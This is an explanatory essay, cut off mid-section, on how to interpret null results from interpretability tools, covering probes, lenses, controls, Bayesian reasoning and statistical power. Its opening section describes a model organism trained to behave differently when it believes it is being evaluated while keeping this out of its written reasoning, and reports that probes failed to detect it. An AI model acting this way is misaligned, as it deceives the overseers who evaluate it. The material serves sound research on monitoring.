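# Checking an interpretability tool on known content before trusting its null results

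## What does it mean when a tool finds nothing in a model's hidden states?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state or activation. Researchers can't tell what information these numbers carry, such as whether the input was in English or French, just by looking at them. They therefore use reading tools, which are methods that turn hidden states into statements about their content. A null result is a tool's failure to find the information a researcher was looking for. It is hard to interpret because the hidden state may lack the information or the tool may be unable to read it. One remedy is to test the tool first on known content,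 meaning information that the researcher has independent grounds to believe a hidden state carries.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) report a null result of this kind in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They wanted to detect when a model takes a prompt for a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Nobody knows which prompts an ordinary model takes for tests, so they built a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden property. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they take the prompt for an evaluation. Further training kept the sign, and most talk of testing, out of the model's reasoning.

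When the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text) named the model as a member of the invented family, § appeared in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 14.8% of its answers to WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share rose from 5.0% to 94.3% when the system prompt also announced an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues then used the sign as a label to test ten linear probes, 22 readouts from a method called the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about hidden states. None of them consistently beat chance.

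A tool may find nothing because the information is absent from the hidden states it reads. The readings here all came before the sign appeared. A model writes by drawing one token at a time, partly at random, so whatever decides the sign may not exist yet at an early reading point.

The information may also be present in a form that the tools cannot read. Donnelly and colleagues fitted every tool on the original model so that no tool could learn what the sign meant. If the fine-tuning changed how the model encodes a suspected test, the tools were fitted to the old encoding.

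The content may also be somewhere the tool didn't read. The team read 11 positions along the prompt, reasoning and answer, chose each probe's layer with the help of the original model, and averaged the Jacobian lens over layers 24 to 58. They would have missed content at another layer or token.

The most mundane explanation is a fault in the experiment, such as a bug, too few examples to separate a weak signal from noise, or labels that are sometimes wrong. The labels only approximately track whether the model recognizes a test, and wrong labels pull even a good tool's score towards chance.

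### How the reading tools work

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict a chosen property from hidden states. The linear probe is the simplest kind. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as

ŷ = g(W h + b)

Here h is the hidden state at one layer, W and b are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property, W amounts to one direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it. A probe with one or more added nonlinear layers can detect more complicated patterns.

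The logit lens needs no training. A model ends with an output layer, a matrix W_U that converts the last hidden state into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that matrix early, to a hidden state from the middle of the network:

logits = W_U h

The highest scores show which words the state already makes most likely. Researchers usually rescale the state first with the model's final normalisation step. The method relies on the assumption that a middle layer stores information in the format the output layer uses, and Barez and colleagues consider this assumption the method's critical limitation. The Jacobian lens tries to correct the mismatch by first multiplying the state by a matrix of the average effects that small changes at that layer have on the final layer.

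A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned features, which researchers then try to match with concepts. Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run and measures how the output changes. An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's hidden states in words. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders are two kinds of activation verbalizer.

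### Three meanings of "absent"

A researcher who reports that a hidden state lacks some information may mean that no method could recover the information from that state. They may mean only that a particular class of tools, such as linear probes, cannot recover it. Or they may mean that the model does not use the information, whether or not any tool could recover it.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) keeps presence apart from linear decodability, and reports a case where the difference mattered. A nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes did, across several languages. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) turns the difference into a number, the probe gap:

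Δ = A_mlp − A_lin

A_lin is the accuracy of reading a concept directly through the model's output layer, as the logit lens does. A_mlp is the accuracy when a small nonlinear network first corrects the hidden state. If A_mlp is much higher than A_lin, the concept is present at that layer in a form the logit lens misses.

A nonlinear probe can find content that a simpler tool misses, but its null results still do not prove that the content is absent. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied 12 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms or past tenses, on six models. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, adding a fixed direction to the hidden states got the model to perform the task, although the logit lens could not find the right answer at any layer. A nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten. No decoder that Nadaf tried recovered it in the other five, so it remains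 unclear whether the original hidden states contained the answer. The successful intervention does not show that they did, because changing the states may have introduced the answer.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) states the standard view that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. Yetman (2025), in the philosophical paper *Representation in large language models*, illustrates the point with a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink in stock at the printing works, but nobody uses that information to find their way around the city. Hidden states can likewise contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

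A model can also use content that a linear probe fails to find, because its later layers are nonlinear. If researchers remove some information and the output stays the same, that does not prove the model wasn't using it, because, as Barez and colleagues note, a second copy or another pathway may preserve the behaviour. Only the complete absence of the information from a state would guarantee both that no tool could read it there and that the model could not use it there.

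### Why a probe rarely shows that information is missing altogether

Information theory makes the broadest claim precise. The mutual information between a target T (the property a researcher looks for) and a representation R (the hidden state) is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the target before observing the state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. Information about the target is completely absent from the state when I(T; R) equals zero.

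The data-processing inequality limits this quantity from above. For any input X and any function f,

I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X)

A hidden state is a function of the model's input, so it can hold less information about a target than the input does, but never more. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) assumes that BERT, an earlier language model, never produces exactly the same vectors for two different sentences. This is a mild assumption for real-valued vectors, setting aside the rounding of computer arithmetic. One could then in principle reconstruct the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors hold exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence does. Under this assumption, information that the sentence reveals can't be completely absent from the vectors.

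A researcher can sometimes tell from a model's architecture, without training a probe, that a hidden state lacks certain information. In a model that processes text strictly from left to right, the state at the fifth token cannot depend on the ninth, so it holds no information about the ninth token beyond what can be predicted from the first five.

What a probe does measure is a lower bound. Pimentel and colleagues show that for any probe q,

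I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

where H_q is the probe's cross-entropy, its average surprise at the correct answers. The difference between the two sides is the probe's own error. Take a property that holds in half of all cases, so that H(T) is 1 bit. A probe that can only ever predict 50% has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, and the inequality then reads I(T; R) ≥ 0. That was true before anyone trained the probe.

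The true mutual information can be far above the bound, as a toy case shows. A hidden state has two coordinates, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the property holds exactly when the two are equal. The state determines the property completely, so the mutual information is the full 1 bit, and a probe that multiplies the two coordinates is always right. But logistic regression, the usual linear probe for yes-or-no properties, learns to predict a probability of 50% for all four combinations, because neither coordinate alone gives any information about the property.

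Estimation error also occurs in practice. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with a control that removes the context around each word. By the data-processing inequality, the true difference in information cannot be negative, but they note that their estimate of it can be. For parts of speech, the estimate for BERT exceeded the control's in only five of eleven languages. They attribute the modest gains to the task, since most words are hardly ambiguous in their part of speech.

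They advised using the best-performing probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. *Pareto Probing* (2020) accepts the mathematics but objects that searching only for the highest accuracy ends up describing the sentence rather than the representation. It therefore weighs a probe's accuracy against its complexity. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes a related point about BERT, whose vectors contain no more information than the original sentence but are far more useful to later programs. Hidden states differ mostly in how easily a given kind of probe or program can extract information from them. A null result from a linear probe is therefore evidence about how easily linear methods can extract the information.

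### Positive and negative controls

Laboratories have long used controls to check doubtful null results. Suppose a pupil tests a white powder for starch with iodine solution, which turns blue-black on starch, and the iodine stays brown. Before writing "no starch", the pupil puts a drop from the same bottle on a slice of potato, which is known to contain starch. If that drop also stays brown, the iodine is bad, and the first result is not evidence that the powder lacks starch. The potato is a positive control, a sample with known content that a working tool must detect. Plain water can serve as a negative control because it is known to contain no starch, so a working tool must detect none in it. If a drop in the water turned blue-black, something would have contaminated the bottle or the dish.

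A positive control for a probe is a set of hidden states that researchers have good reason to believe carry the property the probe is meant to detect. A common negative control trains the probe on randomly assigned labels. If the probe still scores well, its success on the real labels may come from its capacity to fit arbitrary patterns.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example of what can go wrong without a negative control. A standard test for a simplified description of a physical system checks whether the description predicts its own future. A description that maps every state to zero retains nothing about the system, but it predicts its own future perfectly, and it passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

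The same work examined SAE features that researchers had matched to concepts using the text on which each feature was most active. If a match is right, removing the feature should hurt the model's predictions about that concept more than its other predictions. This happened for 45% of the features that could be evaluated, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. The other 55% are null results, which could mean that the features lack the effect or that the removal test is too weak to detect it, so the study ran positive controls on the removal test as well.

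*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) turns the idea into a rule for its own measurements. Researchers compare the tool's scores on known content with the range expected by chance at the same position, given how the hidden states there vary. If these scores fall below that range, the tool cannot discriminate at that position, and researchers should not report that content is absent there.

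### How researchers interpret a failed probe

Recent texts differ in how much they conclude from a failed probe. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses linear probes to look for intermediate steps of a calculation, such as the depth of nested brackets, and takes low accuracy to suggest that the information is either not captured or not linearly accessible. Barez and colleagues give nearly the same two explanations, that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough. They also call it an inappropriate use of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a property is not encoded. Both sets of explanations are incomplete, because a probe at the wrong layer, or one trained on too few examples, also scores low.

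Yetman is more sceptical. He treats a probe's success as good evidence that the content is present, but calls its failure "poor evidence" of absence. He compares the probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but an adult may also follow clues that the child can't. He therefore recommends using many different probes. How far a null result should shift anyone's belief depends on how often the tool finds the content when it is there, and neither verdict gives that rate.

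According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a negative result from a test that intervenes on a model supports only the conclusion "not established". The result covers one intervention at one site and strength, measured on one outcome, so other pathways remain untested.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, calls a negative probe result "weak evidence of absence", limited to linear decodability at the chosen point, and his own experiment supports this. He looked for a trace in hidden states that separates texts a model met in training from texts it did not. Four well-matched comparisons, on models trained on a public text collection called the Pile, came out null. So did his comparisons on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions, which were the closest he had to a positive control. Noise was part of the problem, since the correction he subtracts for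 superficial differences between the sets of questions varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the chance distribution he tests against. Even the deliberately trained models might not contain the trace, because training on a question does not guarantee that the hidden states mark it as familiar. Braun's null results therefore cannot distinguish a missing trace from an insensitive method, and he leaves open whether such a trace exists.

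## How strongly does a null result count against the information being there?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives a measure of how strongly a null result counts against the information being there. That strength depends mainly on the tool's sensitivity, which is how often the tool finds the information when it is present.

Let p be the probability, before the reading, that the hidden state carries the information. Let s be the tool's sensitivity and c its specificity, the share of cases without the information in which it reports nothing. A null can come about in two ways. Either the information is present and the tool misses it, which has probability (1 − s)p, or the information is absent and the tool correctly reports nothing, which has probability c(1 − p). The chance that the information is there after all is the first probability divided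 by the sum of both:

P(present | null) = (1 − s)p / ((1 − s)p + c(1 − p))

Suppose 500 of 1,000 hidden states carry the information, so p = 0.5, and c = 0.95. The tool then correctly reports nothing on 475 of the 500 states without the information. If its sensitivity is 95%, it also misses 25 of the 500 states that carry it, so 25 of its 500 null results (5%) are false. If its sensitivity is 30%, it misses 350, so 350 of its 825 null results (42%) are false. A null result from the less sensitive tool therefore lowers the probability that the information is there only slightly, from 50% to 42%.

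Specificity has little effect here. If it drops from 0.95 to 0.80, the 5% rises only to 5.9%. The prior has a much larger effect. With the better tool, a researcher who was 90% sure the information was present should still give it a 32% chance after a null result, while one who started at 10% should drop to 0.6%.

The same rule is shorter in odds, meaning the probability of presence divided by the probability of absence:

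odds after the null = odds before × (1 − s)/c

The factor (1 − s)/c equals 1 when s = 1 − c. The tool then gives a null result equally often whether or not the information is there, so a null doesn't change the odds that the information is there.

The factors from several null results can be multiplied together, but only if the tools err independently. If each of the ten linear probes that Donnelly and colleagues tried had a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 95%, ten independent nulls would lower a 50% prior to 4.5%. But a change of encoding during fine-tuning could have made all ten fail at once, and ten probes that always succeed or fail together would lower the prior only to 42%, the same as one probe. Yetman's advice to use many different probes therefore depends on the probes being different enough not to fail together.

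### How well do positive controls establish the sensitivity?

Researchers estimate a tool's sensitivity from positive controls, and the estimate has some error. Suppose a tool finds the information in 20 out of 20 controls. A tool with a true sensitivity of 90% would do the same about 12% of the time, so the perfect score doesn't show that the sensitivity is 100%, which would make every null conclusive.

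The chance of n successes in n independent trials is sⁿ. The lowest sensitivity still compatible with a perfect score, at the usual 5% level, is the one for which that chance equals 0.05:

s_min = 0.05^(1/n)

This is a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound. If researchers computed it in many experiments, it would lie at or below the true sensitivity in at least 95% of them. For n = 20, the bound is 0.86. With that value in the formula, the chance that the information is present despite a null result is up to 13%.

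The bound is roughly 1 − 3/n, which is easy to work out in one's head. This approximation, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of s is close to s − 1 when s is close to 1. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to surgeons' claims of zero deaths or complications in a series of operations. After n operations without a given complication, its true rate may still be as high as 3/n. They state the rule for n above 30. Below that it is too pessimistic, as the table shows. The last column assumes a prior of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.95.

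| Controls passed | Exact lower bound on s | Rule of three | Chance of presence after a null, at the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 32% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 21% |
| 20 of 20 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 13% |
| 30 of 30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 9% |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 100 of 100 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 3% |

With three controls, the rule gives a bound of zero, but the exact bound is 0.37. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* applies the rule to an outcome that occurred in none of seven attempts and gets an upper limit of about 0.43. The exact one-sided limit is 0.35.

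The first example assumed a sensitivity of 95%, and supporting that figure takes 59 controls without a miss. Even one miss lowers the bound on sensitivity a lot. A tool that finds the information in 19 of 20 controls has an observed sensitivity of 95%, but its lower bound is 78%, and a null result then leaves a probability of up to 19% that the information is there. The bounds also assume that the controls are independent trials with the same chance of success. Twenty sentences built from one template may amount to far fewer than twenty independent trials.

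The 13% for 20 controls is a cautious upper limit, not a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that upper 95% bounds chosen for caution may backfire when used in further calculations. They would instead carry the whole range of plausible values through the calculation. If every sensitivity from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, then after 20 successes in 20 the average chance of a miss is 1 in 22, and a null leaves a 4.6% chance that the information is there. That figure depends on the starting assumption. Jeffreys's prior, another common default, puts more weight on sensitivities near 0 and 1 and gives 2.4%. Winkler and colleagues note that default priors can conflict in this way, and they recommend using whatever is already known about the case. For a probe, that could include how similar probes have done on similar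 models.

A calculation also becomes more conservative when it contains more than one bound, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises about the rule of three. Suppose the tool also returns a null result on all 20 negative controls, and a researcher enters 0.86 for both sensitivity and specificity. If both true rates were that low, two perfect scores would occur together only once in 400 experiments. The result is therefore much more pessimistic than the "95%" label suggests. A sensible report gives both the average and the bound, labeled as such.

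### Strong content is easier to find than weak content

So far s has been one number, but a tool that reliably finds a strong signal may miss a faint one. Analytical chemists have a standard way of handling this, which is to first measure blanks, a kind of negative control known to contain none of the substance. Random noise makes the readings scatter around zero with standard deviation σ. If the noise follows a bell curve, a threshold at 1.645σ gives a false alarm on 5% of blanks.

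A sample whose true signal is exactly at that threshold will read below it half the time. The signal has to be another 1.645σ higher, at 3.29σ, to be detected 95% of the time. That value is the limit of detection (some laboratories use 3σ). A chemist who finds nothing reports the concentration as below this limit rather than as zero.

A probe's score on a single hidden state works much the same way. A plot of sensitivity against signal strength is called a power curve. Under the chemist's assumptions, it follows directly from the bell curve. The last column again uses a prior of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.95.

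| True strength of the signal | Sensitivity | Chance of presence after a null |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 26% | 44% |
| 2σ | 64% | 28% |
| 3σ | 91% | 8% |
| 3.29σ | 95% | 5% |

The two tools in the first example could therefore be the same tool. It has a sensitivity of 95% for content at 3.29σ and 30% for content at 1.12σ, about a third as strong. Researchers would learn almost nothing about its ability to find content at 1σ from twenty perfect controls at 5σ. To draw the curve, they need controls at several strengths, which they can create by, for example, adding a known signal to hidden states in measured amounts. They then have to estimate how strong the unknown content would be, which is usually the hardest part.

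Most published null results concern an average over many examples. For these, the relevant quantity is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that an experiment would detect with some stated probability, usually 80%. For example, a probe for a yes-or-no property might be tested on 100 examples, half of each kind. Guessing gets 59 or more right only 4.4% of the time, so 59 is the lowest score that counts as significant at the 5% level. A probe with a true accuracy of 55% would score that high in only about a quarter of such experiments. Its true accuracy would have to be about 63% to do so in 80% of them. With 400 examples, the minimum detectable accuracy falls to about 56%, because the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

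*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* recommends computing the minimum detectable effect before running an experiment and reporting it with every null result. In one of its experiments, on 23 pairs of requests, activation patching with the full hidden state lowered a refusal score by 0.0833. Patching only a random three-dimensional part of the state lowered it by 0.0005. The minimum detectable effect was 0.0238, so the second result is evidence that the true effect is probably smaller than about 0.024, but not that it is zero.

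Two effects of similar size can easily fall on opposite sides of these thresholds, and the same work describes how this can mislead. With only 11 pairs, one patch cleared its minimum detectable effect and a comparison patch did not, and the first write-up described this as a difference in kind. A rerun with 23 pairs compared the effects as ratios and found only a difference in degree.

More data doesn't always help. For another model in that study, the confidence interval for a key ratio ran from −2.3 to 4.9. The denominator was stuck near its maximum, so no feasible number of examples would have narrowed the interval. A calculation on saved data showed this before anyone started the rerun.

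### "Not significant" and "zero" are different findings

By the usual convention, a result is not significant if one at least as extreme would occur more than 5% of the time when the true effect is zero. Zero is then compatible with the data, but other values may be too. A probe that gets 54 of 100 examples right is not significantly better than guessing, but the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 44% to 64%, so the probe could be useless or fairly useful.

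Medical researchers have long made this mistake. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, object to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference. They describe a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection treatment called sclerotherapy. The planners calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but the trial enrolled 100. So it had a 5% chance of finding a significant difference even if the treatments differed by as much as the planners considered worthwhile. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

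A test at the 5% level has a specificity of 95%, and this one had a sensitivity of about 5% for the difference that mattered. The factor (1 − s)/c in Bayes' rule is then about 0.95/0.95, or 1. On its own, the "not significant" result should not have changed anyone's mind about whether that difference existed.

Small trials of this sort were common. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 trials without significant results, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978–79. Only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness. They also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only five had found a significant effect, yet the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in deaths. The 19 inconclusive trials helped to delay recognition of a treatment that worked. Researchers continued to mistake inconclusive results for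 evidence of no effect after this warning. In *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004), Altman and Bland criticised a paper that had declared an operation on children's adenoids ineffective, although its confidence interval included an 18% absolute reduction in risk.

To claim that an effect is negligible, a researcher needs a test designed for that claim, such as an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, the researcher sets a margin, which is the largest effect that would be too small to matter. The test then reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the effect is at least as large as the margin and checking whether the data rule this out. If the effect could go in either direction, the researcher runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. At the 5% level, both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside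 the margin.

For a probe, usually only the upper bound on accuracy matters. Suppose a researcher decides in advance that an accuracy below 55% is negligible. If the probe gets 52 of 100 examples right, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 61%, so the accuracy may not be negligible. If it gets 1,300 of 2,500 right, also 52%, the upper bound is about 54%, and the test supports calling the accuracy negligible. The second result is also significantly better than chance, so the effect is real but small, which a report of only "significant" or "not significant" would hide.

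Martin Burton, writing for Cochrane UK, part of a network that reviews medical evidence, describes the same reasoning in medicine. If a treatment shows no detectable difference across enough patients, reviewers can conclude that it "does not work" for practical purposes, because any remaining effect is trivially small. An equivalence test on a probe bounds only that probe's accuracy. Researchers also have to justify the margin, since a probe with 55% accuracy may be useless for reading a single hidden state but quite informative when its results are averaged over thousands.

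### When is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

The title of Altman and Bland's paper, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence," is an old slogan. The philosopher Matthew Brewer traces it to a dispute among nineteenth-century geologists about boulders that didn't match the local rock. One writer argued that Danish pirates had brought some of them to England as anchors, since he saw no ridge of debris like those glaciers leave. In 1895 Thomas Sheppard replied with the slogan, which he credited to the geologist Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell himself argued from missing evidence. He wrote that if the sea had once covered the land, it would have left traces in innumerable places, and geologists had found very few.

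Bell's argument was sound in form, and the slogan is false if one takes it literally. The probability that something is present, before a test, is a weighted average of its probability after each possible result:

P(present) = P(find) × P(present | find) + P(null) × P(present | null)

If both results are possible and a find would raise the probability that the information is there, a null result must lower it. This is because the starting probability equals the average of the probabilities after each result, weighted by how likely each result is. A researcher who counts a probe's successes as evidence therefore has to give its failures some weight too.

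A null result may count only slightly against the information being there. If a tool has a sensitivity of 6% and a specificity of 95%, a null lowers a 50% prior probability that the information is there to 49.7%. Elliott Sober (2009), a philosopher of science, thinks the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" survives because people see no harm in saying that something makes no difference when the difference is small. The slogan is roughly right about insensitive tools but badly wrong about sensitive ones, whose null results can be strong evidence of absence.

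In the limiting case, where a tool could not detect the information even if it were there, a null result counts for nothing. The astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who studies fish by casting a net into the sea, and who concludes from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long. When an onlooker points out that the net can't hold anything smaller, the scientist answers that "what my net can't catch isn't fish," in a passage reproduced by MacTutor, an online history of mathematics.

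Sober uses a version of Eddington's fishing net story to compare two hypotheses: that all the fish in a lake are longer than ten inches, and that only half of them are. If the net lets shorter fish through and fills up under either hypothesis, the catch looks the same, so it can't favour one over the other. The net has zero sensitivity to small fish and never gives a false alarm, so the factor (1 − s)/c in the formula is exactly 1. A logit lens has the same problem with any content that a layer stores in a format the output layer can't read.

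*The epistemology of absence-based inference* uses the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's notion of epistemic coverage to state when an inference from absence is good. Roughly, a source covers a subject if, for most claims about the subject, a person who relies on the source has evidence for the claim exactly when the claim is true. "Exactly when" involves both rates in the formula, because the source must report what is there and not report what isn't.

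Some philosophers defend the slogan on another reading, that absence of evidence is not usually *objective* evidence of absence. Bayes' rule requires the probability of finding the thing if it were present, and that number is often a guess. This is true of many probing results, because no one has measured the probe's sensitivity. Positive controls can answer this objection, at least for content like that in the controls.

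Brewer defends arguing from absence because it provides a framework for further research, a defence that doesn't rely on a high chance of a find. Some geologists infer that plate tectonics began late because certain rocks are missing from older layers, even though erosion or heat might have destroyed them. Brewer considers this justified because opponents then have to explain where the rocks went, and others can test the explanation. That is a good reason to investigate a null further, and interpretability researchers could use it to decide which layer or kind of probe to try next. But it doesn't lower the 42% chance that the information is there after a null from a tool with 30% sensitivity.

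Sober also warns against describing a result only as "null". The principle of total evidence requires people to reason from the most specific description of what they observed, and "the tool found nothing" is often a vague description of a definite number. For the earlier probe on 100 balanced examples, the two hypotheses might be that its true accuracy is 60% and that it is guessing. Any score below 59 is a null, and knowing only that the result was null favours guessing by about 2.5 to 1. But a score of 47 favours guessing by 26 to 1, while a score of 58 favours the 60% hypothesis by more than 3 to 1. A researcher who reports only "not significant" in both cases leaves out that the two scores support opposite hypotheses.

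## Where do hidden representations with known content come from?

A positive control needs hidden states whose content researchers know without relying on the tool under test. Sources that give more certainty about this content are less realistic. At one extreme, researchers write a network's weights themselves and can list what every hidden state contains. At the other, they put a fact into an ordinary model's prompt and must check whether the model's later hidden states retain it.

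### Networks that run a known program

The idea of testing tools on a fully understood system predates today's language models. In 2002, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether the methods of molecular biology could fix a radio. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, chose a more complex device, the processor of an early Atari games console. Engineers had already reconstructed all 3,510 of its transistors from photographs, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall and record every transistor. They then analysed the recordings with standard methods from neuroscience.

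One of the methods, Granger causality, tests whether the past activity of one region helps predict another region's future activity. For Pitfall, it detected no influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, on the registers, which store other values. The accumulator does affect the registers, so this was a false null on a system with a known answer. There were also false positives. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording recommended that neuroscientists check their methods on artificial systems before using them on brains.

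*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) does something similar for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It presents a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer's weights. The compiler lists the program's variables and the values each can take, converts each operation into part of a layer, and orders the operations. It then reserves separate directions in the hidden state for each variable and writes the weights.

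One of their programs computes, at each token, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. One of the 14 coordinates in the compiled network's hidden state holds this fraction, but it stays empty until the second attention layer, where the network combines information from different tokens. After this layer, a working probe should read the fraction exactly. Before it, each hidden state depends only on its own token and position, so no probe can do better than a guess based on those two. The network therefore provides a positive control after the second attention layer and a negative control before it.

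Compiled networks give more exact knowledge of their content than any other source, but they are unusually easy to read. Each variable has its own coordinates, whereas trained models tend to pack many features into overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar". They tried to make the networks more realistic by training them to use fewer coordinates, but this made the ground truth less reliable. Although one compressed network still sorted numbers almost perfectly, it had apparently switched from marking each number's target position with a separate coordinate to storing the position as a single number. A researcher who relied on the original description could mark a correct reading as wrong.

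In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train networks by the usual method while forcing them to follow a chosen program. They run each network on two inputs and copy one component's activation from the second run into the first. They do the same with the corresponding variable in the program, and training penalises the network if its output differs from the program's. They also copy activations for components that have no counterpart in the program, and penalise any change in the output. Without this second penalty, those components still influenced the answers.

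The collection has 86 small transformers, including one that follows a simplified version of a mechanism other researchers had found in a real language model. Researchers know which component of each network carries out which step, but not which directions it uses to store the result. The match between components and steps is also slightly uncertain. When Gupta and colleagues replaced each component's activation with its average, only the components in the program affected the output, but when they replaced activations with zeros, other components did too. They concede that the networks may not follow the programs entirely, though many researchers consider replacement with zeros unreliable.

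Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a worst case, arguing that a tool that fails on such simple networks will also fail on large models. One of their own results casts doubt on this. Some tools that rely on gradients (measures of how small changes affect the output) did poorly, and the gradients in these networks were tiny, possibly because training continued until every swap gave the right output. If so, the way they built the networks caused the failures, and the same tools might do better on an ordinary model. Each network also performs only one task, so the benchmark can't show whether a tool would find the same content among thousands of other features.

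### Tasks with a known sufficient statistic

Researchers can also leave the network free to find its own method and choose a task that any good method must solve with the same information. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to a particular question. Suppose a network sees a series of coin flips and has to predict the next one. Each series comes from a different coin, and all biases are equally likely. After k heads in n flips, the best possible prediction for the probability of heads is

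P(heads) = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

The order of the flips makes no difference. Seven heads in ten flips can occur in 120 different orders, and the best prediction for all of them is 8/12, or 67%.

If a trained network's predictions match this formula, its last hidden state must contain the formula's value, because the network computes its prediction from that state alone. Anyone who knows n can then work out k, provided the match is close enough. With 10 flips, one more head changes the best prediction by 1/12, or about 8 percentage points, so a network that is always within 4 points of the formula must distinguish neighbouring counts. With 100 flips, one more head changes it by only about 1 point, so predictions within 4 points no longer show that the hidden state contains the exact count.

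Such a task establishes the minimum that the final state must contain. It doesn't show which earlier layer the count first appears in, or whether the network stores the count, the fraction of heads or only the prediction. The network may also remember the order of the flips, so a tool that finds the order hasn't necessarily given a false alarm, and researchers can't use the order as a negative control.

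### Concept vectors added to a model's hidden states

Researchers can also insert content into an ordinary language model while it is running. Lindsey (2026) calls this concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for "all caps", Lindsey recorded a model's hidden states on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gets a vector for any word by taking the hidden state at the end of the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracting the average for 100 unrelated nouns.

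Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, add the vector to the hidden state h in measured amounts:

h ← h + α r v

Here v is the concept's direction scaled to length 1, r is the typical length of a hidden state at that layer, and α is the strength. At α = 1, the added vector is as long as a typical hidden state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* instead multiplies the original vector by α without rescaling it, so a strength of 4 there is not the same amount as in the work of Rubin and colleagues.

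Researchers know exactly which vector they added, how strongly, and at which layer and tokens, but they don't know in advance that it represents the concept, because the two prompts used to compute it can differ in other ways. They can check by adding the vector while the model writes and seeing whether the text is about the concept. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the "cat" vector made the model talk about cats without being asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, dropped the concept "xylophones" because its vector did not make their model talk about xylophones.

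Later layers can weaken or transform a vector that passes this check, so its presence is guaranteed only at the layer where researchers add it. When Bazzani and Mossing added concepts at layer 12, their tool named them more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24, even though they had trained the tool on layer 24. To test only the tool, researchers should add the vector to the states the tool reads, because adding it earlier also tests whether the model carries the content forward.

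### The spike-in test

Chemists sometimes suspect that other substances in a sample are interfering with a measurement. They then add a known amount of the substance they are looking for to the same sample and check whether the instrument finds it. Interpretability researchers can do the same with the hidden states that gave a null result:

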